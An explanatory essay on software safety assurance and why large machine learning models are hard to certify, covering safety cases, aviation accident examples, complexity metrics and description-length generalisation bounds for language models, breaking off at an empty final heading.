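# Why Large Machine Learning Models Cannot Be Assured Like Ordinary Software, and What Can Be Argued Instead

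## What does an assurance argument have to show?

Software assurance is the branch of engineering that gives people grounds for trusting a program before they depend on it. Where a failure could injure someone, as in an aircraft, a reactor or a medical pump, a regulator usually wants more than a record of successful tests. The developer has to provide an assurance argument, which explains why the tests, reviews and analyses together justify putting the system into service. Engineers have long built such arguments for ordinary software and are now trying to build them for machine learning models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote.

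### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Much of the vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO 15026. It defines assurance as having good reasons to be confident that a claim holds now or will hold later, a definition cited in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). A claim is a true-or-false statement that some clearly defined property of a system stays within stated limits. Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as test results, proofs, review records or operating history. An assumption is something the argument takes as true, typically about the system's operating environment. The assurance argument is the reasoned, auditable document that connects the claim, evidence and assumptions.

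When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument and its evidence a safety case. The British defence standard 00-56, the starting point for *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013), requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a braking system on dry roads therefore does little to show that the same system is safe on ice.

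An airliner's ground-braking software, for example, controls the spoilers (panels on the wings) and thrust reversers that help slow the aircraft after touchdown. Deploying them in flight could be catastrophic, so the top-level claim is that the software deploys them on the ground and never in the air. The software cannot directly sense whether the aircraft is on the ground, so the designers rely on measurements such as the weight on the landing gear and the speed of the wheels. The argument needs evidence that the code responds correctly to those measurements, which tests and code review can supply. It also depends on the assumption that an aircraft that has landed always produces those measurements. Engineers often draw such an argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, evidence at the bottom and assumptions at the side.

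An assurance argument can fail even when all its test results are accurate. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls an argument valid if evidence supports every claim and that evidence rests on factual, objective data, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). The braking argument could fail because it has almost no evidence about how aircraft land, even if its evidence about the code is flawless.

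### The "4+1" principles

Standards for safety-critical software differ widely in their terms and recommended techniques. *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, by Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, identifies four principles that these standards share, plus one that governs how thoroughly to apply the others. It uses accidents to show what most of the principles are for.

**Requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards.** The usual evidence is a hazard analysis. In a fault tree, for example, analysts start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then write a requirement for each dangerous software failure. Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, had a fault called "key bounce", in which the software read one keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 millilitres an hour could become 100. A general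 requirement that the software be correct would not have led anyone to look for this fault.

**Detailed requirements must keep the intent of the general ones.** Engineers break a broad requirement into narrower ones until a programmer can implement them, and they record which came from which. This record, called traceability, lets a reviewer follow any piece of code back to a reason it exists, but a link between two documents does not prove that they mean the same thing.

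The landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in heavy rain on 14 September 1993 shows the difference. In simplified form, its software allowed the spoilers to deploy only if each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it allowed the thrust reversers to deploy only if the weight condition was met. The crew had banked the aircraft to the right for an expected crosswind, so only one side touched down, and the wheel on that side slid over the water without spinning up. Neither condition was met, and the pilot could not override the software. The aircraft ran into an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The software had met its specification (the explicit statement of what it must do for which inputs), but the specification did not capture the intent behind it.

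**The software must satisfy its safety requirements.** Evidence for this claim is the most plentiful. Developers test the software against each requirement and measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that those tests execute, to find untested code. Colleagues review the code, and static analysis tools check it for faults such as division by zero without running it. For the most critical functions, engineers may add formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Hawkins and colleagues point out that all of these methods have limits: tests are incomplete, reviews are subjective, and a proof depends on the accuracy of its model of the system. Investigators thought NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander because a software error shut down the descent engines too early. Testing had not adequately stressed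 the software with brief, false touchdown signals.

**Developers must find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not foresee.** Some of it comes from plain mistakes, which code review and static analysis can catch. Some comes from design decisions that looked harmless. About four years before a 2005 flight from Perth, the software on a Boeing 777 correctly excluded a faulty accelerometer, but a restart cleared the record of the fault. When the backup accelerometer also failed on that flight, the software went back to using the broken one, and the crew had to disengage the autopilot and return to Perth. Only an analysis of how the design could cause hazardous behaviour would have been likely to reveal this flaw.

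**Confidence must match the software's contribution to risk (the "+1").** If the Boeing 777's primary flight computer failed, the pilots could lose control of the aircraft and have no backup, so its developers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, an independent hard-wired system backs up the computerised reactor protection, so the engineers could accept less confidence in the software alone. Designing a system so that less depends on one component matters for machine learning, where confidence in that component is hard to establish.

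Three standards require most of this: DO-178C for airborne software, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems across industries, and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. They measure criticality differently. IEC 61508 bases it on how much risk reduction the system has to provide, the DO-178 series gives more weight to the severity of a failure, and ISO 26262 also considers whether a driver could still control the vehicle. All three rely heavily on requirements. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, listed 66 assurance objectives, including documented requirements, traceability to code and test coverage. In *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby says DO-178B is about correctness, not safety, because safety analysis ends once engineers have written the system requirements, and the remaining task is to implement them faithfully.

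A standard can leave much of the safety argument unstated. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* warns that gaps in the unstated part may go unnoticed, since a developer only has to produce the evidence that the standard lists. An explicit safety case can fit the particular system more closely, but it does not guarantee quality either. The same paper gives the example of a British Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006, whose safety case an independent review later found to be worthless.

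### What a trained model is

Nearly all of this evidence depends on someone having written down what the software should do and then written code to do it. Developers use machine learning largely for tasks where nobody can do this. For example, no programmer knows how to describe what a pedestrian looks like as rules about pixel brightness.

A neural network, the most common kind of large model, is in effect a very long formula. An image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The numbers it multiplies by, and some that it adds, are the network's parameters, also called weights. A single layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplying weights, and the largest models have up to trillions of parameters.

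Developers choose a network's architecture (the number of layers and how they connect) but not the value of each parameter. They typically start with random values and run the network on an example whose right answer they know. A loss function measures how wrong the output was. The training program then uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in that direction. It repeats this over many examples. Training a large language model starts with the same procedure, using the next piece of a text as the right answer.

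People can review the training program as ordinary software, but no individual parameter it produces corresponds to a requirement, so code review and structural coverage are much less useful for checking the parameters. A trained model can also cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, the computer may execute every multiplication correctly while the model fails to detect a pedestrian. Another road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, which arise from the limits of a function rather than a fault in it. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues conclude in *The Safety of Autonomy* that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods where machine learning handles perception or decisions. That seems right as far as the principles go, but the Warsaw problem, in which a specification drifts from its intent, becomes more pressing when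 a data set replaces much of the specification.

### From correctness to a failure rate

Engineers can hope that a small, carefully written program contains no dangerous fault. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that anyone can hope for this with a learned model in a real application, because failures are too easy to find. A realistic claim is therefore about how often the model fails. Such a claim has precedent. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) observe that safety engineers already tend to specify the integrity of a whole system, hardware and software together, in numbers such as failure rates.

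One such number is the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, which IEC 61508 uses. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, and for a classifier each input counts as one. The pfd then depends on which inputs turn up, so the definition needs an operational profile: the probability with which each input occurs in real use. For a network N that sorts inputs into classes, Bensalem and colleagues write the expected error as

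G = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × Op(x)

Here f(x) is the correct answer for input x, and Op(x) is the probability of x under the operational profile. The bracketed term equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the sum is the total probability of the inputs the network gets wrong. Machine learning researchers call G the generalisation error. With errors counted this way, it is the same quantity as the pfd.

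A made-up pedestrian detector shows how much depends on the profile. Suppose that its error rates are fixed and that two cities use it.

| Conditions | Error rate | Share of inputs, dry city | Share of inputs, wet city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
| Rain by day | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| Rain at night | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| **Resulting pfd** | | **0.38%** | **2.36%** |

The same network fails about six times as often in the wet city as in the other. A test set with equal numbers of images from each condition would give a third failure rate, about 7%. A failure rate is therefore not a usable claim without an operational profile.

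The equation also has limits. It requires a specification, at least in principle, that gives the correct answer for every input. It treats all errors alike, although mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is probably less dangerous than mistaking a pedestrian for open road. It describes only the classifier, while the car may capture the same pedestrian in dozens of successive frames and can tolerate one misclassification.

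*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* defines a safety claim for a learned component using assumptions the developer states about the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs, for example that the model locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. The component is acceptably safe if, on inputs that meet the assumptions, it fulfils the guarantee with at least an agreed probability. This is difficult to show because nobody knows the true distribution of inputs for something as open as city traffic, so developers measure a failure rate on samples and infer the real rate from it.

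### Three sources of assurance uncertainty

The difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate on the road is one form of assurance uncertainty, the lack of knowledge about whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. Better statistics remove only part of this uncertainty. A confidence interval estimates how far off a result might be because the sample was small. It does not measure whether the sample resembled real traffic or whether the engineers understood what can go wrong in traffic. Those questions require judgement, and more test images of the same kind will not answer them.

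In *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, Burton and Herd (2023) attribute the uncertainty to complexity. They assert that the ability to argue safety depends on the complexity of the task and its environment, of the training and test data, and of the model. They offer this as a position to debate, and it should be tested against the evidence.

For a pedestrian detector, the task and environment create uncertainty before any training begins. People vary widely in shape, clothing and posture, and engineers have no complete definition of what counts as a pedestrian. One remedy is to simplify the task by requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. The data add uncertainty when they come from the wrong places, omit rare situations or are labelled incorrectly. The model adds more because its architecture and number of parameters make it hard to predict how it will respond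 to an unfamiliar input, or whether it will classify two nearly identical images the same way.

Model size is therefore only one part of one of the three. Making the network smaller would not define "pedestrian" for its developers or correct a mislabelled image. It might well make performance worse, since a model that is too simple for its task misses relations that matter, while one that is too complex may fit irrelevant noise. Bensalem and colleagues similarly divide the generalisation error into estimation error, approximation error and Bayes error. Estimation error is how much worse the trained network does than the best possible network of the same architecture. Approximation error is how much worse that best network does than the best possible classifier of any kind. Bayes error is what even the best classifier would get wrong, for instance because two people label the same image differently.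 A larger architecture can reduce the approximation error but not the Bayes error.

A simple case gives the thesis some support. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a 2021 project in which Burton and colleagues built a safety argument for a learned function, and presents that argument as convincing and comprehensive. They could build it because they established the relevant properties of the environment and the model with high certainty. But both the function and the learning technique were simple, so the case does not show which of the two made the argument possible.

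## How is the complexity of a trained model measured, and does it predict failure?

If a model's complexity adds to assurance uncertainty, as Burton and Herd propose, engineers need a way to measure that complexity so they can compare models or write a limit into a standard. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* borrows a definition from complexity science, under which a system is complex if interactions between its parts produce some behaviour that nobody could predict from knowing the parts and interactions alone. This definition fits neural networks well but provides no unit of measurement, so researchers have proposed dozens of measures. To be useful in an assurance argument, a measure should be higher for models that fail more often on new inputs. Fifty years ago, programmers hoped to find a similar measure for ordinary code.

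### Complexity metrics for code

The best-known code metric is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It is calculated from a graph of a routine, with blocks of statements as nodes and possible jumps between them as edges, and is the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus two. For a well-structured routine, this equals the number of branching statements plus one. A routine with three "if" statements in a row scores 4, although there can be up to eight different routes through it. McCabe wanted to find routines that would be hard to test or maintain, and he did not think length alone would identify them. He suggested an upper limit of 10.

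Later studies found that McCabe's metric tracks code length. Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025) describes it and Halstead's rival metric, which counts operators and operands, as complicated ways of counting lines. The problem is worse when such metrics are used to predict faults. According to Never Work in Theory's *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (2011), El Emam and his colleagues repeated earlier experiments on object-oriented metrics and separated each metric's effect from that of code size. They found that size accounted for all of the significant variation. Long classes contain more faults and also score higher, so the metrics had seemed to predict faults but added nothing to a line count.

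*Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (2014) examined 17.8 million Java methods from 13,000 open-source projects and found only a moderate linear correlation between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code, because methods of the same length varied so much in complexity. An extended version of the paper found the same in 6.3 million C functions. The correlation grows when analysts add up both numbers over larger units such as files, which helps explain why earlier studies had reported a strong one. Cyclomatic complexity can therefore distinguish a long list of assignments from code with many conditions, but it has predicted faults in whole programs poorly. A complexity measure for models should likewise be tested on whether it predicts errors better than size does, and size itself may predict them badly.

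### Parameters, linear regions and VC dimension

Cyclomatic complexity is useless for a neural network because the code that runs the network is short and hardly changes as the network grows. The parameter count is easy to obtain and determines how much memory and computation the model needs, but it is a poor guide to what the model computes. If an engineer copies a neuron along with all its incoming weights, then halves the outgoing weights of both copies, the network has more parameters but gives exactly the same output for every input.

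Error also does not rise steadily with the number of parameters. In 2019, Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal described a pattern they called double descent. As they enlarged a model, its error on new data first fell, then rose to a peak near the smallest size at which the model could fit its training data exactly, and then fell again. A rule that limited parameters to limit errors could therefore make a model worse.

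A more refined measure counts the pieces that make up a network's function. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so each unit acts as a kind of branch. The network applies a single linear formula to all inputs that switch the same units on and off, and such a set of inputs is called a linear region. Montúfar, Pascanu, Cho and Bengio proved in 2014 that the maximum number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For example, two ReLU units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that the output rises and then falls. A second pair folds the result again, which produces four pieces. With one pair per layer, 20 layers use 40 units and produce 2²⁰ pieces, or about a million.

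Hanin and Rolnick showed in 2019 that ordinary networks have far fewer regions than this maximum. They proved that, in a network with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, however many layers those neurons occupy. In their experiments, the count stayed at a similar scale during training. Small random changes to the folding network's weights also destroy most of its pieces. The theoretical maximum therefore does not describe the networks that training produces.

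The number of regions affects how much work a formal proof takes, because the proof may have to treat many regions separately. Its weakness as a predictor of failure is that it does not depend on which answers are correct. A network with very few regions can still put the boundary between "pedestrian" and "road" in the wrong place.

Classical learning theory uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way, using two labels. Straight lines in a plane, for instance, can separate three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. For ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian proved in a 2019 paper that the largest VC dimension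 grows roughly as W × L × log W. Depth therefore adds flexibility even if the parameter count stays the same.

The VC dimension gives a generalisation bound, which is a proved upper limit on a model's error on new inputs from the distribution it was trained on. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the true error exceeds the training error by at most √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of independent training samples. The bound is useful when d is much smaller than n, but in modern networks d is usually larger. For a network with 1.6 million parameters trained on 50,000 images, d/n would be 32 even if d were no larger than the parameter count. The bound would then be above 100%, so it would not rule out any error rate.

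### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017, *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues, largely ended the hope that a cleverer calculation would rescue bounds of this kind. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. A standard image network with about 1.6 million parameters still learned to reproduce all the labels, but it was wrong on about 90% of new images, the same as guessing. The same architecture trained on the true labels was right on about 86% of new images, even without the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation.

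The experiment limits how tight a large family of bounds can be. A VC bound depends on the architecture and the number of samples, and it must hold for any distribution of labels. It must therefore allow for the network that memorised noise, whose test error exceeds its training error by 90 percentage points. The same bound applies to the useful network, where the difference is about 14 points. Better mathematics cannot tighten the bound to 14 points, because it would then be false for the network that memorised noise.

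Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on the actual training inputs, fails more directly, since the fit in the experiment was nearly perfect. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (2026) adds that algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model changes if one training example changes, is also insufficient given this result.

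*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a useful measure of complexity has to depend on the parameter settings that training found, or on how it found them. Of the settings that let a flexible network fit its training data, some get new inputs right and others get them wrong. Training usually finds ones that get new inputs right when the labels are real.

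### Norms, margins and sharpness

Many complexity measures start from the size of the weights. A layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input, so the product of all the layers' spectral norms bounds how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes. The path norm is computed by multiplying the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, adding up the products and taking the square root. Both numbers are small for a network whose output changes slowly with its input, and theorists had reason to think such a network would generalise better.

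The norm of a network's weights is hard to interpret alone, because doubling the weights of the last layer raises the norm and doubles the scores but leaves every decision unchanged. Researchers often cancel this effect by dividing the norm by the margin, the difference between the network's score for the right class and its highest score for a wrong one.

Sharpness measures record how much the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly. If it hardly rises, the solution is flat, and the exact parameter values presumably matter less. PAC-Bayes theory turns this intuition into bounds on a model's error on new data. The analyst takes a distribution over parameter settings that all work well and compares it with a distribution fixed before seeing the data. The closer the two are, the tighter the bound. But simple sharpness measures depend on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU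 network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function the same but can greatly change the measured sharpness.

By 2020 there were so many candidate measures that Jiang, Neyshabur, Mobahi and colleagues compared them in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, a common kind of image model, varying seven choices such as the learning rate, depth and width. They stopped training each network at the same training loss so that the networks were comparable. For each of more than 40 measures, they checked whether networks with higher values also had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. They also checked this when only one of the seven choices changed, because a measure could otherwise appear to predict the gap just by tracking depth, for example.

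Many norm-based measures did badly, and some ranked the networks in the wrong order. Sharpness measures based on PAC-Bayes did best overall, but a good average can hide failures in particular conditions. In a follow-up the same year, Dziugaite, Drouin, Neal and colleagues found that no measure predicted the gap reliably in every condition they examined.

More recent work has found a further problem. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested how these measures respond to small changes in the training recipe that barely affect test error. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on between 100 and 50,000 examples from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With one common optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), the path norm began at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the data grew. With another optimiser, Adam, it was about 0.1 and no longer fell steadily.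 Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold sent it back above 100,000. Under a standard that limited the path norm, a network could therefore pass or fail because of a routine setting that has almost no effect on its error rate.

The path norm also kept changing after the network classified every training image correctly. It fell slowly with the first optimiser and rose about a hundredfold with Adam. One of the better PAC-Bayes measures was less sensitive to settings such as the choice of optimiser, but it gave almost the same values for three data sets on which the networks' error rates were far apart.

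The choice of optimiser can change what a network learns, so a measure that is sensitive to the optimiser may be working correctly. Zhang and Louis accept this, but argue that the measure should then change together with the test error. They also prove that two training schedules can produce identical functions at every step while the weights in one grow without limit. Measures that depend on the raw size of the weights can therefore change when what the network learns does not. The optimiser comparison is less conclusive, because two networks with equal error rates may still fail on different inputs, though nobody has shown that the path norm can detect that difference.

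In the same tests, the parameter count was among the most stable quantities, but only because training cannot change it. The paper's preferred bound is based on how likely a network with random weights would be to fit the training set. This bound ranked the data sets correctly and was reasonably tight. However, it is computed from an approximation to very wide networks and does not depend on the parameters that training found, so a carefully trained model and a carelessly trained one with the same architecture and data would receive the same value.

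### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the redundancy that makes parameter counts misleading. For example, if a model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, outputs w₁ × w₂ × x, and the correct output is zero for every x, the model is perfect whenever either parameter is zero. The best settings therefore form two crossing lines instead of a single point.

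The theory measures complexity by how quickly the region of settings with near-minimal loss shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered. For an ordinary model with two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below some small ε form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. In the toy model, the loss is proportional to w₁²w₂² and the area shrinks roughly with √ε, so the same change makes it only about 10 times smaller. The exponent of ε, which is 1 in the ordinary model and 1/2 in the toy model, is called the learning coefficient. It equals half the number of parameters in an ordinary model but can be much lower in a redundant one.

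The coefficient is called local when it describes the region around one trained solution. In 2023 Lau, Furman, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it for neural networks. Their method randomly perturbs the trained parameters while pulling them back towards the solution, and records how far the loss rises on average. Unlike the parameter count, the coefficient depends on what the network has learned, and rescaling the weights does not change its true value.

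The theory also relates the coefficient, λ, to error. For a Bayesian learner, which averages over many parameter settings, the expected excess loss on new data approaches λ/n as the number of samples n grows. An engineer cannot use this formula in a safety case as it stands, because it describes an average in the limit of very large samples, it applies to a kind of learner that almost nobody deploys, and the estimate of λ for a large network depends on the settings of the sampling procedure. Estimates of λ may help researchers see when a network's internal structure changes during training, but they do not bound the error rate with a stated confidence.

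### Description length and the bound it gives

Description length does provide such a limit. It is the number of bits needed to specify the trained model exactly, in a code chosen in advance. The idea is that a model that merely memorised its data would need a long description, while one that found regularities could have a short one. The argument for the bound has three steps, which *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) summarises as Hoeffding's inequality plus a union bound.

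Suppose first that someone fixes a model before seeing any data, then tests it on n independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality states that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than t with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). A trained model needs more caution, because training chose it precisely for doing well on those samples. The argument therefore has to cover every model that training could have chosen. With K bits there are at most 2^K of them, so the probability that any of them is off by more than t is at most 2^K × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives

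true error − training error ≤ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This formula does not include the parameter count, so a model with a billion parameters could have a tight bound if it had a short description. The bound holds only if the samples are independent and the developer chooses the code without looking at them.

Only the part of the model that depends on the data counts towards K. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* uses this to explain why AI research agents that repeatedly consult the same validation data overfit it so little. If those data can influence the final model only through a short message, the number of possible messages limits the overfitting, however large the model is.

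Consider a classifier with a billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, and 10 billion independent training samples. Without compression, K is 16 billion bits and the bound on the gap is about 0.74, so even if the model made no errors in training, its true error rate could be as high as 74%. If someone could compress the model to 100 million bits, the bound would fall to about 0.06. Both bounds are non-vacuous, since they exclude some error rates, and a theorist would consider the second a success. But to support a claim of at most one failure in a million, the bound would have to be about 60,000 times smaller than the second.

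More data would tighten the bound very slowly, because it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The compressed model would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ independent samples to bring the bound on the gap down to one in a million. Better compression would not be enough either, because with 10 billion samples at 95% confidence, the ln(1/δ) term alone keeps the bound above one in a million, even for a model described in zero bits.

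The square-root formula is looser than necessary for a model that makes no training errors. A model with a true error rate above ε would get all n samples right with a probability of at most e^(−nε), so the same counting argument limits the true error rate to (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n when there are no training errors. The following table uses 10 billion samples and 95% confidence.

| Length of description | Bound on the gap, any training error | Bound on true error, no training errors |
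|---|---|---|
| 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) | 0.74 | above 1, so vacuous |
| 100 million bits (12.5 megabytes) | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| 14,400 bits (1.8 kilobytes) | 0.0007 | 0.000001 |

A claim of one failure in a million is therefore possible in principle, but only if the model's description fits into 1.8 kilobytes, about a page of plain text. The training labels would also have to be free of errors and ambiguity, or the model could hardly match all 10 billion of them.

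### How short a description can researchers find?

Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a network, so every bound uses the shortest one that someone has found. Early compression methods worked on the parameters. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces their development from 2018, when Arora and colleagues related a network's description length to how well its layers withstand perturbation, to 2019, when Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters or stored them with less precision. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues trained image networks inside a small random subspace, so that a few numbers determined all the weights, and obtained the tightest bounds of that kind.

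A tight bound does not necessarily explain why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis analysed the 2022 bounds and found that a large share of each bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was high because compression had damaged the network. The complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, and was similar for an easy and a hard data set. This is a serious criticism of the bounds as an explanation of generalisation. In an assurance argument, a bound would still be valid for the compressed network, but that network would be worse than the one the developer wanted to ship.

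Another family of methods describes the training that produced the network. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits the first batch of data, both train on it, and their copies remain identical. As the network improves, it predicts each new batch better, so each batch takes fewer bits to send. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a quantity from this process called prequential regret, essentially the extra loss from having to predict each batch before learning from it. They prove that this regret limits the description length of networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its correlation with generalisation error was above 0.9. The result is strong but covers only two small image datasets, and earlier measures also looked good until researchers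 varied the training recipe more widely.

Prequential coding wastes bits because it transmits the exact data, including details that teach the network nothing. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this waste by training a student network on text that the student itself generates. At each step, the student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A teacher network, trained on real data, selects one by a rule that makes the selected batches look like the teacher's own output. The student then trains on that batch. The description of the student consists only of the selected candidates' numbers. When the student's output already resembles the teacher's, an early candidate suffices, and its number takes few bits.

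Language models with 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, needed only about one bit per parameter under this scheme. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) Larger models also needed fewer bits in total than small ones to reach the same loss, which suggests that more parameters don't always mean more complexity. Description length also depends partly on the skill of whoever did the compressing, so a model that looks complex under one code may be simple under another.

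The measure can also detect memorisation. When the researchers trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the description grew faster. The bound was tightest after about one pass through the data.

### Bounds for language models

The bound above requires a loss with an upper limit. A classifier's error rate lies between 0 and 1, but a language model's training loss has no upper limit. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. As that probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. Researchers therefore mix the model's prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing, which guarantees every token a minimum probability. A bound counts as non-vacuous if it is lower than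 the loss from uniform guessing over the whole vocabulary, which is about 11 nats for about 50,000 tokens.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, some with more than 800 million parameters. They bounded the average loss per document and assumed that each document was an independent sample. This gave them a small sample size, so they had to compress the models heavily. They trained only a short list of numbers, which a fixed random projection expanded into changes to the network's weights. The models with the best bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

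Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) took the next step in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counting tokens as data points and evaluating models on a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the proof compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given all the text before it. These differences average out over a long sequence even when the tokens depend on each other. However, the resulting guarantee only limits the average loss if a new next token were drawn after each context in the sample, and does not extend to new contexts.

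With so many tokens, light compression was enough. The researchers used published versions of LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, with each weight stored in two bits. They could guarantee that the most probable prediction of the 7-billion-parameter model was wrong at most 47.5% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter model the limit was 58.3%, although larger models in the family had a lower loss on the same data. The reversal comes from the complexity term in the formula above, which at two bits per weight is roughly 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. The larger model probably makes fewer errors, but its guarantee is weaker because its file is bigger. Versions tuned for conversation, which are the ones most people use, also had weaker guarantees than the original models.

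A bound of this kind can still establish that a network learned more than which words tend to follow each other. The best bound for GPT-2, an older model family, was 7.6 bits per token. Models that predict the next token from counts of short word sequences did no better than 10.5 bits, and they got worse with longer sequences because they had to store so many counts.

Two later papers tightened the result. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) obtained non-vacuous bounds for models stored at four bits per weight and trained with an efficient ratio of data to parameters. They used the fact that a model's loss usually varies much less than its theoretical maximum would allow. Qiu and colleagues used their shorter descriptions in the same theorem to get better guarantees for models of up to about a billion parameters. For a 247-million-parameter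 model that predicts text one character at a time, the gap between training loss and guaranteed loss fell to 0.26 nats.

| Work | Models | What the bound limits | Sampling assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | Heavily compressed GPT-2 variants, up to more than 800 million parameters | Average loss per document | Independent documents | Better than guessing |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2, 7 to 70 billion parameters, 2 bits per weight | Next-token error and loss | Contexts fixed, next tokens drawn anew | Error at most 47.5% (7 billion) and 58.3% (70 billion) |
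| Finzi and colleagues, 2025 | Models trained with an efficient ratio of data to parameters, 4 bits per weight | Next-token loss | Contexts fixed, next tokens drawn anew | Better than guessing |
| Qiu and colleagues, 2026 | Student models up to about 1 billion parameters | Next-token loss | Contexts fixed, next tokens drawn anew | Gap of 0.26 nats at 247 million parameters, by character |

Guessing uniformly at random among the 96 characters in that model's vocabulary gives a loss of about 4.6 nats, so a gap of 0.26 nats is about 6% of that. The probability the model typically gives to the right character could be lower than in training by a factor of about 1.3.

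The bound from Qiu and colleagues covers the student, not the teacher that trained on real data, so a developer would have to deploy the student to benefit from it. Nobody has written out the short description, because finding the numbers of the accepted candidates would take an impractical amount of computation. The researchers instead calculate how long the description would be and show that the actual length should differ very little. The mathematics is sound, but an assessor could not check the certificate by decoding it.

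Other researchers are trying to measure complexity in units that are easier to interpret than bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a bound in which complexity depends on how many concepts a simplified version of the model uses from a larger dictionary. The bound adds penalties for what the simplification loses and for inputs that the chosen concepts fail to cover. The coverage penalty rests on an assumption that a developer would have to defend for the inputs the system will receive in use.

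The bigger difficulty is that all these bounds limit average next-token loss, which is only loosely related to harm. Suppose a model summarises a patient's notes in 1,000 tokens and gives the correct digit of a drug dose a probability of 1% instead of 99%. That adds about 4.6 nats to the loss on one token but less than 0.005 nats to the average, which is far too little to show up in even the best of these bounds, yet the dose could be wrong by a factor of ten. A guarantee about harmful outputs would need independent samples of complete tasks, each judged acceptable or not, and there are far fewer of those than tokens.

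### Which measures could serve as evidence?

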